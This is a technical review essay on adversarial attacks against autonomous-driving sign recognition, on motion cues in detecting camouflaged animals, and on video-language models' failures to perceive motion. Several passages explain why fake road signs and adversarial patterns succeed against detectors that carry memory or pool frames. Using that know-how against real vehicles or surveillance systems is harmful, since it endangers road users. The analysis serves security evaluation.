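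Some systems have no tracker. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small robot cars in which a neural network turns each camera image directly into a steering command. They projected false lane markings onto the track, which made the cars steer well off their normal course. A tracker with an H rule would have ignored a false object that appeared for only a frame or two, but these markings stayed for 8 seconds, so a short memory would not have filtered them out.

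### Signs that a car remembers

Production cars offer a harder test, because an attacker can't choose the detector or see its output for each frame. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tried published attacks on four car models. Two of the 30 combinations of car and attack succeeded (6.67 per cent), compared with an average success rate of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

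The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because papers on these attacks usually report a rate per frame, while the tests on cars counted combinations in which the attack changed what the car recognised. If the car remembers earlier frames, some of the gap would appear even with the same detector.

Many commercial sign readers have a form of memory that the study calls spatial memorization. A tracker with R = 60 drops an object after two seconds without a detection, but spatial memorization keeps a sign in memory until the car has passed it.

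Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one, so the study measures the two attacks separately. SysHA measures whether a hiding attack succeeds against the whole system, which requires keeping the sign out of memory for the entire approach. SysAA does the same for an appearing attack, which makes the system recognise a sign that isn't there and only has to get the false sign into memory once. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to register a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides a real sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance has a 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, probability of hiding it for the whole approach. A fake sign that the car recognises only 10 per cent of the time at each chance has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, probability of being recognised at least once.

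In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as road signs but most people don't. At night, their fake stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8 per cent of frames, but they calculated that it would succeed every time against a system with spatial memory.

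Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks on production cars. One model in the NDSS study, labelled C1, had no spatial memory but still resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on C2, which had spatial memory. C1 more likely resisted because the patterns transferred poorly, and they may not have fooled its detector for even a moment. The same could be true of the other cars, since a dashboard display can't show whether the detector made no mistake or memory corrected one.

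The results for fake signs also suggest that transfer matters. Ma and colleagues tested an older fake stop sign that fooled YOLOv3, the detector used to make it, in 98.6 per cent of test images, but fooled six of seven other detectors less than 7 per cent of the time. Their own fake fooled the eight detectors 82.7 per cent of the time on average. When they drove two production cars past fakes made with their new method, the cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, with ten runs in each setting. The team moved each car away between runs to clear its memory, so that one success could not carry over into the next run. Better transfer seems to have removed an obstacle that had stopped earlier fakes, although the two studies may not have used the same cars.

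A car may display a sign on its dashboard without acting on it. Ma and colleagues tested the car's driving response only in simulation, where it stopped for their fake sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older fakes. They attribute the difference to recognition range. YOLOv3 recognised an older fake only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's driving, but recognised the new one from as far as 30 metres.

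Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-authored the tracker attack, the stop-sign simulations and the fake-sign study. His teams have reported both that memory defeats published attacks and that redesigned attacks can overcome it, so the work doesn't obviously favour either side. Independent tests on production cars would still strengthen the case for memory, especially if they recorded the detector's output before the memory processed it.

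## How much motion helps machines find camouflaged animals

Memory can help track an object only after the detector has found it, and the detector may miss an animal that closely matches its background. Researchers who work on video camouflaged object detection try to use the animal's movement to find it. People find moving targets easily, thanks to common fate, so machines probably gain something from motion too. But most published comparisons change several things at once, and the gain from motion looks smaller than the headline scores suggest.

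### The videos

Until 2020, the main test set had nine short clips. Lamdouar, Yang and colleagues then collected 141 YouTube clips for Moving Camouflaged Animals (MoCA), the dataset introduced in *Betrayed by Motion* (2020). They drew a box around the animal in every fifth frame and labelled how it was moving. The animal is travelling in 59.3 per cent of frames, moves only part of its body in 32.1 per cent, and is still in 8.7 per cent. *ZS-VCOS* (2025) notes that some of the animals are not camouflaged at all.

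*Implicit Motion Handling for Video Camouflaged Object Detection* (2022) dropped the clips with obvious animals and added pixel-by-pixel outlines, called masks. This version, MoCA-Mask, became the standard benchmark. Two larger datasets followed, *MSVCOD* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) and *CAMotion* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Clips | Clips for testing | Annotated frames | Subjects |
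|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCA | 141 | 141 | 7,617 | 67 kinds of animal |
| MoCA-Mask | 87 | 16 | 4,691 | 44 species |
| MSVCOD | 162 | 41 | 9,486 | Animals, people, vehicles, medical targets |
| CAMotion | 474 | 115 | 30,028 | 151 species |

MoCA-Mask has only 16 test clips, and the animal fills less than 3 per cent of the image in nearly all of them, so results on a few tiny animals can change the average substantially.

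Gao and colleagues sorted their clips by what moves. Only the object moves in 73 clips, only the camera in 29, and both in 60. They also cut stretches in which the object became visible because it or the background changed. This keeps the clips difficult, but it may remove some of the moments when movement reveals the object. If so, results on the dataset understate how much motion helps.

Yao and colleagues labelled their clips with eight attributes: small animals, large animals, several animals, uncertain edges, partial occlusion, thin body parts, animals leaving the view, and motion blur. Outlining these animals is hard for people too. Annotators spent 3 to 20 minutes on each image, and more than 60 per cent of their first attempts failed a check.

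### Computing the movement first

Explicit designs estimate the movement and then look for a region that moves differently from the rest. The model by Lamdouar and colleagues begins with optical flow, which gives each pixel x in frame t a displacement F(x) such that

I_t(x) = I_{t+1}(x + F(x)),

where I is the image. The next step is to work out how the camera moved. A small network takes the displacements on a 64 × 64 grid and fits one transformation to them, a homography, which can shift, rotate, stretch and tilt the whole image. It learns to give points that fit the transformation a weight near 1 and the others a weight near 0, so that the animal has little influence on the estimate.

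The model then uses the transformation T to lay the second frame over the first, and subtracts:

R = |T(I_{t+1}) − I_t|.

The background should cancel out in the difference image, leaving mostly the animal's edges. Another network takes the flow and the difference image for a series of frames and outputs a mask for each frame. It carries memory both forwards and backwards through the series, which helps it keep track of an animal that pauses. On live video, it would have to wait for the later frames.

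The difference image is included because flow is inaccurate at edges. Flow software tracks a patch of the image by looking for a similar patch in the next frame. A patch at the edge of a toad contains both toad and leaf litter, which moved differently, so no single displacement fits. If the toad were conspicuous, the change of colour would help show where one movement ends and the other begins, but background matching removes that clue. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add in *YUV20K* that the repetitive textures of camouflaged animals make flow noisy, since a patch may have several equally good matches.

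Aligning the frames has limits. A homography describes the background exactly only if the scene is flat or the camera turns without changing position. If the camera moves sideways through a wood, parallax leaves the edges of the trunks in the difference image along with the animal's. A still animal cancels out with the background. If an insect sits on a swaying petal, both appear in the difference image because both move.

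Yao and colleagues computed optical flow for some of their clips and saw the same pattern. The flow showed part of the outline of a moving clownfish and a willow warbler, but it was not useful when the camera changed position or the animal hardly moved.

### Letting the network compare frames

Implicit designs give the network several frames without computing optical flow, and the network learns whatever comparison between them helps it draw the right mask. SLT-Net, the model published with MoCA-Mask, compares the features of neighbouring frames and then processes a longer series of frames.

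Gao and colleagues' OSCNet is simpler because it uses only the current and previous frames. It cuts both into patches 4 pixels wide. Self-attention compares patches within a frame, and cross-attention compares patches of the current frame with patches of the previous one. The network alternates between the two over four stages, and a decoder turns the result into a mask.

Suppose a patch of moth wing matches a patch two positions to the left in the previous frame, while the bark around it matches patches in the same position. The network can learn that this difference means "animal". But it can also treat the earlier frame as a second photograph in which the wing is a little easier to see. Both would raise its score, but only the first uses motion. Researchers can use random-dot videos to test whether a network uses motion.

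Liu, Ye and colleagues tried to make implicit comparison work for animals that dash or change shape. Their network predicts an offset for each pixel and gathers features along the resulting path. If it gathered them at a fixed position instead, it might pick up background after the animal has moved.

### The same model with parts removed

Lamdouar and colleagues tested versions of their model on MoCA and compared them with COSNet, a video model that uses colour images without flow. They scored each model by the average IoU between the true box and a box drawn around the predicted mask.

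| Model | Animal travelling | Animal moving part of its body |
|---|---|---|
| Flow and memory | 0.313 | 0.178 |
| Flow and alignment | 0.299 | 0.156 |
| Flow, alignment and memory | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| COSNet, appearance only | 0.359 | 0.351 |
| Flow, alignment, memory and appearance | 0.450 | 0.380 |

When the animal travelled, motion alone scored 0.12 higher than appearance. When only a leg or a head moved, motion scored 0.14 lower, presumably because the model outlined the moving part and left out the rest. Adding appearance to motion nearly doubled the score for partial movement but slightly lowered the score for travel.

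I'd expect from this that motion is worth a lot when the whole animal moves, and the table is the clearest evidence for it.

The comparison put the appearance side at a disadvantage, though, because COSNet was trained on ordinary videos, not camouflaged animals. The added appearance model was not tested on its own, and the scores exclude frames without motion, where a motion model is weakest.

Li, Fu and Zhao (2025), in *Mamba-based Spatio-Frequency Motion Perception for Video Camouflaged Object Detection*, removed parts of a newer model, Vcamba, one at a time. The full model's IoU on MoCA-Mask was 0.370. It fell to 0.356 without the module that subtracts neighbouring frames, and to 0.357 without either of the two modules that follow features over five frames.

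Changing the backbone, the part of the network that first turns each image into features, while keeping every motion module made a much larger difference. IoU was 0.369 with the chosen backbone, 0.364 with PVTv2, 0.294 with ViT and 0.200 with the older Res2Net-50. Switching to Res2Net-50 lowered IoU about twelve times as much as removing any one motion module.

This comparison can understate how much motion helps, because the remaining modules can partly compensate for a missing one and none of the runs removes them all. But drops of 0.014 on 16 clips are also hard to tell from noise, since published scores for SLT-Net on the same test set range from 0.258 to 0.310, depending on which team ran it.

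A rougher way to separate the two effects is to compare Vcamba with image models with the same kind of backbone. SINet-v2, an image model built on Res2Net-50, scored 0.153. The full Vcamba leads it by 0.216, but Vcamba with Res2Net-50 leads by only 0.047, so nearly four-fifths of the lead disappears. With a ViT backbone, Vcamba scored 0.294, and the better of two image models scored 0.212. The remaining leads of 0.05 and 0.08 also reflect other differences between the models, such as their decoders and perhaps their training data. In Li and colleagues' own results, the backbone explains most of the lead over image models that they take as confirmation that motion cues are valuable.

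*Green Video Camouflaged Object Detection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose steps are easier to separate. An image model first estimates whether each pixel in each frame belongs to an animal. A second classifier then revises each estimate using the estimates around the same position in earlier and later frames. IoU on MoCA-Mask was 0.216 with consecutive frames, 0.240 with frames further apart, and 0.243 with both. Wider spacing may help because slow animals move further between frames, or because the views are more varied. The comparison doesn't include the image model's score on its own, so it doesn't show how much the extra frames added.

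### Image models against video models

On MSVCOD, where Gao and colleagues trained all the models on the same clips, the video models SLT-Net and OSCNet reached IoUs of 0.673 and 0.695, against 0.604 for ZoomNet, the best image model. A difference in backbone could account for the whole gap. ZoomNet uses ResNet-50, an older backbone, while SLT-Net uses a newer transformer, and a similar change of backbone raised the score by 0.16 in the Vcamba experiment. A model that used only optical flow scored 0.246.

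Gao and colleagues broke down the results by subject for some of the models in this test. Those models did best on animals and worse on people, vehicles and medical targets, so results for animals may overstate how well machines would find a camouflaged truck.

Yao and colleagues ran 13 image models and five video models on CAMotion. The table shows IoU for some of them. Only EMIP, from *Explicit Motion Handling and Interactive Prompting for Video Camouflaged Object Detection* (2024), computes flow explicitly.

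| Model | Input | CAMotion | MoCA-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGINet | Single images | 0.551 | 0.357 |
| ZoomNeXt | Video | 0.523 | 0.422 |
| EMIP | Video and flow | 0.506 | 0.292 |
| PUENet | Single images | 0.493 | 0.212 |
| SLT-Net | Video | 0.485 | 0.272 |

The image model HGINet came first on the larger dataset, which surprised Yao and colleagues, who had also developed HGINet. Its input images had nearly 1.8 times as many pixels as ZoomNeXt's, which should help with small animals. ZoomNeXt did better on MoCA-Mask. So a strong image model can match today's video models on many clips, but motion may still help a model that is equally strong on single images.

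The closest thing to a matched pair is the video and image versions of ZoomNeXt. On CAMotion, Yao and colleagues report an S-measure of 0.779 for the video version and 0.774 for the image version. S-measure is a score for how well the predicted shape matches the true one, where 1 is perfect. They ran the image version to compare datasets, not to measure the effect of motion, so the training may have differed in other ways.

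The choice of training images seems to matter more. The same image version scored 0.836 on CAMotion after training on COD10K, a set of still photographs of camouflaged animals. Assuming both tests used the same clips, that beats all 18 models in the main comparison. COD10K has far fewer training images than CAMotion has training frames, but a model probably learns more from photographs of different scenes than from many nearly identical frames of one animal.

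### Where the models fail

The hardest conditions on CAMotion were small animals, uncertain edges, occlusion and several animals at once. A small animal covers few pixels for either kind of model to use, and optical flow is least reliable at uncertain edges.

Clips with motion blur, which often means fast movement, were relatively easy for the four models in this analysis. Two of those models process only single images, so the animals in these clips may have been easier to see even without motion cues.

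Image and video models also make different mistakes. The image model, HGINet, was better at telling an animal from a confusing background, but sometimes lost it in a later frame after outlining it well. The video model, ZoomNeXt, kept its masks steadier through occlusion and camera movement, but when it mistook a piece of coral for the animal, it could repeat the mistake in the following frames. For a system that only needs to raise an alert, losing the animal after a good detection may not matter much, but a persistent error could look like a real track.

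Liu, Ye and colleagues found a similar trade-off between explicit and implicit designs. They trained four video models on their own 91-clip dataset and tested them on others. EMIP beat their own model on MoCA-Mask, this time including its training clips (IoU 0.722 to 0.632), but did worse on the old nine-clip test set (0.405 to 0.505). They attribute the reversal to EMIP's reliance on flow, which they say works for large movements but fails for subtle ones. That fits the MoCA results for travelling and partly moving animals, but nine clips are too few to establish it, and they don't break down the scores by movement.

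### Pointing out the animal first

General video segmenters are trained on far more varied video than any camouflage model. Meta's SAM 2 normally starts with a prompt, in which a user marks an object in one frame, and then follows that object through the others. CamSAM2 is a version adapted to camouflage.

Yao and colleagues removed the first-frame prompt so that SAM 2 and CamSAM2 had to find the animal themselves. On CAMotion, SAM 2's IoU was 0.003 and CamSAM2's was 0.328. On MoCA-Mask, they scored 0.035 and 0.019, respectively. These results show that SAM 2's memory can't replace the initial discovery, but they provide little evidence about how well it follows a camouflaged animal once someone has pointed it out, which is the task it was built for.

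TSP-SAM, a 2024 model, generates its own prompts for the original SAM, so it doesn't need a person to supply them. In the MoCA-Mask results that Gao and colleagues collected, it reached an IoU of 0.345 with point prompts and 0.388 with box prompts. The higher score with boxes suggests that locating the animal is a large part of the problem, since a box gives the segmenter more information about the animal's location.

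How researchers make these datasets gives some indirect evidence about prompted models. Gao and colleagues outlined the object in one frame, used another segmenter, DeAOT, to carry the mask forward, and then corrected one frame in every second of video. They ran DeAOT again from the corrected frames in both directions, and people fixed the remaining errors. The method evidently saved work, but a model that needs a correction every second is not following the animal unaided. A fair test would give SAM 2 and its successors one correct prompt and measure how long they keep track of the animal, with separate scores for when it moves and when it stops.

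### A comparison that would settle it

To measure how much motion helps, researchers would need to train one network several times with the same backbone, image size and training clips, changing only the frames it receives. One version could get the current frame repeated five times, another five frames taken seconds apart, and a third five consecutive frames. Repeating the frame keeps the network the same size but adds no information. The widely spaced frames add other views of the animal but little usable movement, while the consecutive frames show it moving from nearly the same view.

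If the three versions scored 0.50, 0.54 and 0.55 on travelling animals, most of the benefit of video would come from extra views. If they scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60, it would come mainly from motion. Each version would need several training runs to distinguish a difference of 0.01 from chance.

The experiment would also need separate scores for animals that travel, animals that move only one part, animals that stay still, and clips in which only the camera moves. It should include clips with no animal, because a model that mistakes wind-blown bushes for animals can still have a good IoU if every test clip contains an animal. CAMotion's 115 test clips would be a reasonable starting point. Repeating the experiment with a weak and a strong backbone would show whether motion matters less as image models improve.

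## Do video models detect motion or only combine appearances?

Networks that find camouflaged animals may use the animal's movement, or they may only combine its appearance across frames. The difference matters for a camouflaged army truck, because paint that fools a model in one photograph may also fool it in ten. Random-dot videos can show which a model does, because their individual frames contain no appearance cues to combine.

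### Averaging the same mistake

A common way to use several frames is to pool features along optical flow. The model estimates how each point moved, fetches the features of that point from neighbouring frames, and averages them. For position x in frame t, the pooled features are

g_t(x) = Σ_k w_k f_{t+k}(x + F_k(x)),

where f_{t+k} stands for the features of the frame k steps away, F_k(x) is how far the point moved between the two frames, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Following the flow keeps the model from averaging the truck's door with the trees that filled the same pixels a moment earlier.

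The flow determines where the model fetches features, but the average, g, contains only those features. A truck driving left and the same truck parked would give the same average if the camera saw both equally clearly. So a model of this kind uses motion to locate features, then discards the motion even though it could reveal the truck.

Whether the average helps depends on the errors in it. Suppose a detector reports a truck when its evidence is above 0. A plain truck gives an average of 1, and glare, sensor noise and the like add a random error with a standard deviation of 1, independently in each frame. An adversarial pattern lowers the evidence by 1.5 in every frame, to an average of −0.5. Averaging nine frames cuts the random error to a third but leaves the 1.5 untouched:

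| | Chance of detection from one frame | Chance from the average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 84% | 99.9% |
| Truck with the pattern | 31% | 7% |

Pooling the nine frames makes the detector more accurate on the plain truck but less accurate on the patterned one. If the detector processed each frame separately, it would detect the patterned truck in at least one frame in 96 per cent of passes, because random errors sometimes produce a correct detection.

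The detector's designers could recover some of this by retraining. If the empty road averages −2, the pooled evidence for the patterned truck is far higher, and a threshold of −1.25 would separate the two well. But this only works if the truck's features still differ from those of its surroundings. Good background matching shrinks that difference, and an adversarial pattern can too.

### Attention and the order of frames

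Many newer models use attention instead. The model compares a patch's query q with a key k_j from every other patch, including those in other frames, and averages their values v_j:

output = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i).

Attention gives the most weight to patches that resemble the query, which can also reinforce a mistake. On the truck's door, for example, the pattern produces features typical of foliage. Suppose the match score q·k for a door patch is 2 with door patches and 0 with wheel patches, which carry no pattern and are the best evidence that the object is a truck. With one patch of each, the door gets e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent of the weight. Ten frames supply ten of each, so the door's share stays at 88 per cent.

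If a video model adds a code for place and time to each patch, its attention can represent motion, for example by matching a moth's wing to its earlier position. But training only rewards correct answers, and in most videos the model can get those from appearance alone.

A model that doesn't encode time loses the order of the frames. In *ViTAL-X*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) joined two clips in both orders, A then B and B then A. Models that average frame features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gave both versions the same score for any caption, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Such a model can't distinguish a truck entering a wood from one leaving it.

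### Forty flow networks and a model from 1998

Optical-flow networks estimate motion, so they should depend less on appearance. Tangemann and colleagues tested this on 40 such networks, covering the main designs since FlowNet 2.0 and several training datasets, and compared them with Simoncelli and Heeger's motion-energy model.

They left each motion estimator as it was and trained the same small segmentation network on its output, so that differences in the final outline would come from the motion estimates. The training material was 901 computer-generated videos of one object moving in front of a moving background. Another 100 videos, with different objects and backgrounds, served as the test. The researchers then replaced the content of the test videos with 500 dots that followed the original motion, each lasting eight frames, and ran every model again without further training. The scores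 are average IoU:

| Motion estimator | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++, trained on Sintel | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMA, best version on ordinary videos | 0.895 | 0.054 |
| GMFlow, best flow network on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |

Both sets of videos had the same motion, so an ideal motion estimator would have scored about the same on both. FlowFormer++, the best network on ordinary videos, scored nine-tenths lower on the dots. Older networks tended to do better on the dots than newer ones, with GMFlow as the main exception.

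The motion-energy model had the advantage of using nine frames, while flow networks normally compare two. Tangemann and colleagues therefore gave many of the networks the flow from the middle frame to each of the eight others. FlowNet2 SD improved from 0.828 to 0.878 on ordinary videos but fell from 0.377 to 0.221 on dots. This control included neither GMFlow nor FlowFormer++, so extra frames might still help the strongest flow network. OCLR, a more elaborate segmentation model that also uses optical flow, scored 0.838 on ordinary videos and 0.026 on dots, so the small segmentation network is unlikely to be the cause of the low scores on dots.

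A more likely cause is how the networks find matches. A flow network extracts features from two frames and matches similar ones. It learned those features from textured scenes, so they may not represent scattered dots well. The motion-energy filters instead respond directly to changes in brightness across space and time.

Tangemann and colleagues also retrained the motion-energy model. When they adjusted the first stage and retrained the second from scratch, it scored 0.827 on ordinary videos and 0.395 on dots. When they trained everything from scratch, it scored 0.593 and 0.027. The same design can therefore generalise to dots or fail almost completely, depending on its weights, and training on ordinary videos made it worse on dots.

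In the shape experiment, the models did the same task as the twelve people by outlining the moving shape and choosing whichever of the two options overlapped more with the outline. Many flow networks scored near chance, and only the motion-energy model did about as well as people. Some participants reported occasionally pressing the wrong key, which lowered their scores slightly. Because the group included newcomers as well as trained vision scientists, the experiment is good evidence that people can do the task without special training, but twelve people are too few to show how much ability varies.

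The result shows that a flow network's estimate of motion can depend heavily on what the moving surface looks like. This matters for camouflage because a truck's crew controls its appearance. The result doesn't show that optical flow would miss a painted truck, however. A real truck has shadows, edges and blotches large enough for a flow network to match, and none of the networks were trained on dots.

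### Words hidden in moving noise

Video-language models, which answer written questions about a video, did even worse on a similar test. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame looks like noise. Of these, 210 show words, 184 show objects and 57 show moving scenes.

To hide a word, the software makes two fields of random black and white speckles. It shows one field inside the letters and the other outside them, and scrolls the two in opposite directions. A viewer can see the word only while the video plays. For the moving scenes, the software starts from a depth map, an image whose brightness shows how far away things are. It scrolls the speckles where the map's brightness falls within one range and keeps the rest still.

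Six people each tried to identify the content of all the videos, with an average accuracy of 98 per cent. All 29 models in the results table, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0. Prompts that explained how to look for the motion made no difference. Some models repeated part of the question, and others described cats and buildings. The models also scored 0 when another language model judged whether each answer was at least close in meaning to the correct one.

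Video-language models often receive only some of a video's frames, so the frame rate could explain the failure. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different rates:

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

At low frame rates, the speckles jump too far between frames for people to match them. If they move 2 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, they move 12 at 5 frames a second and 60 at 1. Most models take 1 frame a second by default, according to *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). People couldn't read the videos at that rate either. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore tested four models at the same range of rates as the people, and all four still scored 0 at 30 frames a second. A low frame rate therefore can't fully explain the failure of those four, which included GPT-4o but no Gemini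 models.

The models did much better when other software drew the motion as visible outlines. Upadhyay and colleagues computed optical flow with the Farnebäck method, a 2003 algorithm that uses no neural network, and drew onto the frames the boundaries between areas that moved differently. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 0 to 51.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose to 59.1 per cent. These percentages match 218 and 250 correct answers out of 423, so this test probably left out 28 of the object videos.

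This is the most useful result for anyone building a surveillance system. A simple method could extract an outline from the motion in the videos, and the models could often interpret it. A system could run such a method alongside its video-language model. But the outlines hardly helped with moving scenes, where one model got one of the 57 videos right and the other got two, while people averaged 94 per cent. When a body's arms and legs move in different directions, the outline is broken, but people evidently don't need a complete one.

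The Farnebäck method's success on SpookyBench doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of newer flow networks on Tangemann and colleagues' dots, because the two tests differ a lot. SpookyBench fills the frame with speckles, and in its word and object videos each region moves steadily in one direction. Tangemann and colleagues used 500 short-lived dots, freely moving objects and moving backgrounds.

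### Is the design to blame?

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models have "a fundamental architectural inability" to process information that only motion carries. Their main evidence is that InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 0 on the test videos after training on 100, 400 and 1,100 SpookyBench-style videos, for 30 passes through the data.

At most 1,100 examples is a small amount of training for such a hard task. The models had to learn to detect motion in noise, and then to read words and recognise objects from it. ViTAL-X used about 1.2 million pairs of videos and captions to teach a model something simpler, the order and direction of events. Upadhyay and colleagues could have used more examples, because their program can generate as many noise videos as they like. Their results leave open how the models would do with a thousand times as many.

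Another, easier task was to report whether a video contained a hidden shape at all. After 80 passes, the video model VJEPA-2 was right on 52 to 56 per cent of the videos it had trained on, and the image model DINOv3 on about 53 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. DINOv3's failure was predictable, because the setup averaged its features over the frames. VJEPA-2's result is more surprising, because it combines information across space and time.

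But large networks can usually memorise 100 examples, even ones with random labels, so a network that fails to learn its training examples may have received unsuitable input or training settings. Shrinking the frames may have removed some of the signal. The original frames are 960 by 540 pixels, with speckles 1 to 3 pixels wide, and the classifiers received clips at 256 by 256. If the software averaged pixels when it shrank the frames, it merged about eight into one and reduced the contrast of the finest speckles to roughly a third.

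Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0 per cent on the yes-or-no task, where a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50. This suggests that it didn't give usable answers, in which case the score doesn't measure whether it perceives motion.

The paper's analysis of signal strength also fits poorly with a score of 0 for every model. It reports that word detection was near zero below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels and jumped to 85.7 per cent above it. If that ratio measures the contrast between the two directions of motion, the word videos average 8.3 decibels, so most are above the threshold and the models should have read them. If it measures how visible the word is in a single frame, the result concerns appearance rather than motion. Either way, the paper should explain more clearly which videos and models produced the 85.7 per cent, given the overall score of 0.

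Having only six raters is a minor weakness by comparison. Each rated the whole set, and the lowest score anyone got in any category was 91 per cent. More raters would make the 98 per cent figure more precise, but they wouldn't remove the large difference between it and the models' zeros. The age of the models matters more. The newest in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. The zeros are therefore good evidence about that generation of models, but only weak evidence about what any video-language model can do.

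### Inside one model

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the architectural explanation by tracing how Qwen2.5-VL-7B combines frames. Its research team overlaps with the one behind ViTAL-X.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image encoder first merges frames in pairs, using one set of filter weights for the earlier frame and another for the later one. The two sets have to differ to detect change. For example, weights of −1 and +1 give 1 when a pixel turns from black (0) to white (1), and −1 when it turns from white to black. Weights of +1 and +1 give 1 in both cases, so the direction of the change is lost. The encoder's two sets are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same pattern of weights), so it mostly averages each pair of frames.

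After that, attention inside the encoder stays within each pair of frames. The language part of the model can compare pairs later, but only through features the encoder has already computed. To read a word in moving noise, the model would need features that preserve the positions of individual speckles, and training on ordinary videos does little to make an encoder preserve them.

A simple test supported this account. A line continued from one frame into another, and the model had to identify which region it connected to. The model could follow the line within a pair of frames but not from one pair to the next, even when the line was 10 pixels wide.

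This design limit could easily cause failures like those on SpookyBench, but it concerns only one family of models. Google and OpenAI don't publish how their models work internally, so similar scores don't show that those models fail for the same reason.

### Camera movement and hidden parts

Software that looks for a moving truck from a drone has to separate the truck's motion from the camera's. In their REVEAL stress tests, Sethuraman and colleagues tested whether models can recognise camera motion. They gave the models videos of still scenes and asked whether the camera panned left or right, tilted up or down, or zoomed in or out. People were right 98 per cent of the time on 50 clips. Eight models scored between 13.7 and 24.3 per cent, where guessing would give 16.7.

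The lowest score is consistent with guessing. It is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' view that models scoring below 16.7 per cent lean systematically towards wrong answers. Guessing would score 16.7 per cent on average, but the reported percentages fit a test of 300 clips, on which it would often score 2 or 3 points higher or lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.3 per cent is probably slightly better than guessing. None of this affects the main finding, because the gap between the models and people is so large.

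They also trained simple classifiers to identify the camera's motion from the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With four possible answers, the classifiers reached 39.3 per cent accuracy on the encoder's features and 32 to 37 per cent on later ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The 39.3 per cent suggests that the encoder's features contain a weak motion signal, although the researchers conclude that the encoder never represents the motion. A more complex classifier might find more.

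Another of their tests resembles a truck passing behind tree trunks. They blacked out all but 24 of 128 vertical strips in each frame and changed which strips were visible from frame to frame, so that a few frames together showed the whole scene. People kept 97 per cent of their correct answers on questions about the order of events. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74 to 8 per cent, although it received 24 frames a second. The models could also answer that the video didn't show enough to tell, so some of the loss may be caution instead of error.

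A control experiment tested whether the black strips were simply confusing the models. It used still images cut into quarters, shown either one after another or together in a single frame. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40 per cent of questions correctly when the quarters appeared one after another and 76 per cent when they appeared together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4 and 48 per cent, and people 84 and 96. The content was the same both times, so most of the models' difficulty came from having to combine it across frames.

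### Order without motion

Newer models use the order of frames. The TimeBlind benchmark contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same things and differ only in what happens over time, such as a person shaking a cup or holding it still. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers are reversed between the videos, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. People scored 98.2 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2 and GPT-5 46.3, while guessing would score 6.3.

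When Li and colleagues shuffled the frames, GPT-5's score fell from 46.3 to 3.0 per cent. With a single frame, it scored 4.5 per cent. GPT-5 therefore depended on the sequence of frames, which makes "time-blind" too strong a term for it. Both Li and colleagues and Upadhyay and colleagues use that term to describe current models.

A model can use the order of frames without detecting motion. The models received one frame per second, so a door might appear closed, then half open, then open. A model can recognise these three states and put them in order without measuring any movement, but this method would fail on a truck that looks like foliage in every frame. Questions about speed, force and other qualities of an event come closer to testing motion detection, and on these Gemini 3 Pro dropped to 37.3 per cent and GPT-5 to 32.4 per cent.

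Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose with the frame rate to 56.2 per cent at 5 frames a second, then fell to 49.7 per cent at 10. A model that measured motion well should have benefited from the higher rate, since movement is easier to follow in smaller steps. However, the extra frames also greatly increased the amount of input, which may have overloaded Gemini.

A model may represent the order of events but not use it. Sethuraman and colleagues' REVEAL tests included videos played backwards, such as a candle that grows instead of melting, and the models often described them as running forwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a classifier could tell forwards from backwards with 73.1 per cent accuracy using the encoder's features, but with only 51 to 53 per cent using the late layers of the language model; guessing would give 50. This comparison is rough because the researchers used different kinds of features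 at the two stages, but accuracy also fell from about 68 per cent to near chance within the language model, where the method stayed the same. The model probably relied on how such events usually happen instead of what the video showed.

### Training a model to notice change

Two recent methods suggest that training can correct part of this. One of them, ViTAL-X, reverses or reorders a video and rewrites its caption to match, so the model must use the order to find the right caption. It also replaces average pooling with a small network that takes a time encoding as input. Sethuraman and colleagues report that ViTAL-X, with 0.4 billion parameters, outperforms models with 7 billion on tests of temporal understanding. Because they changed both the design and the training, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

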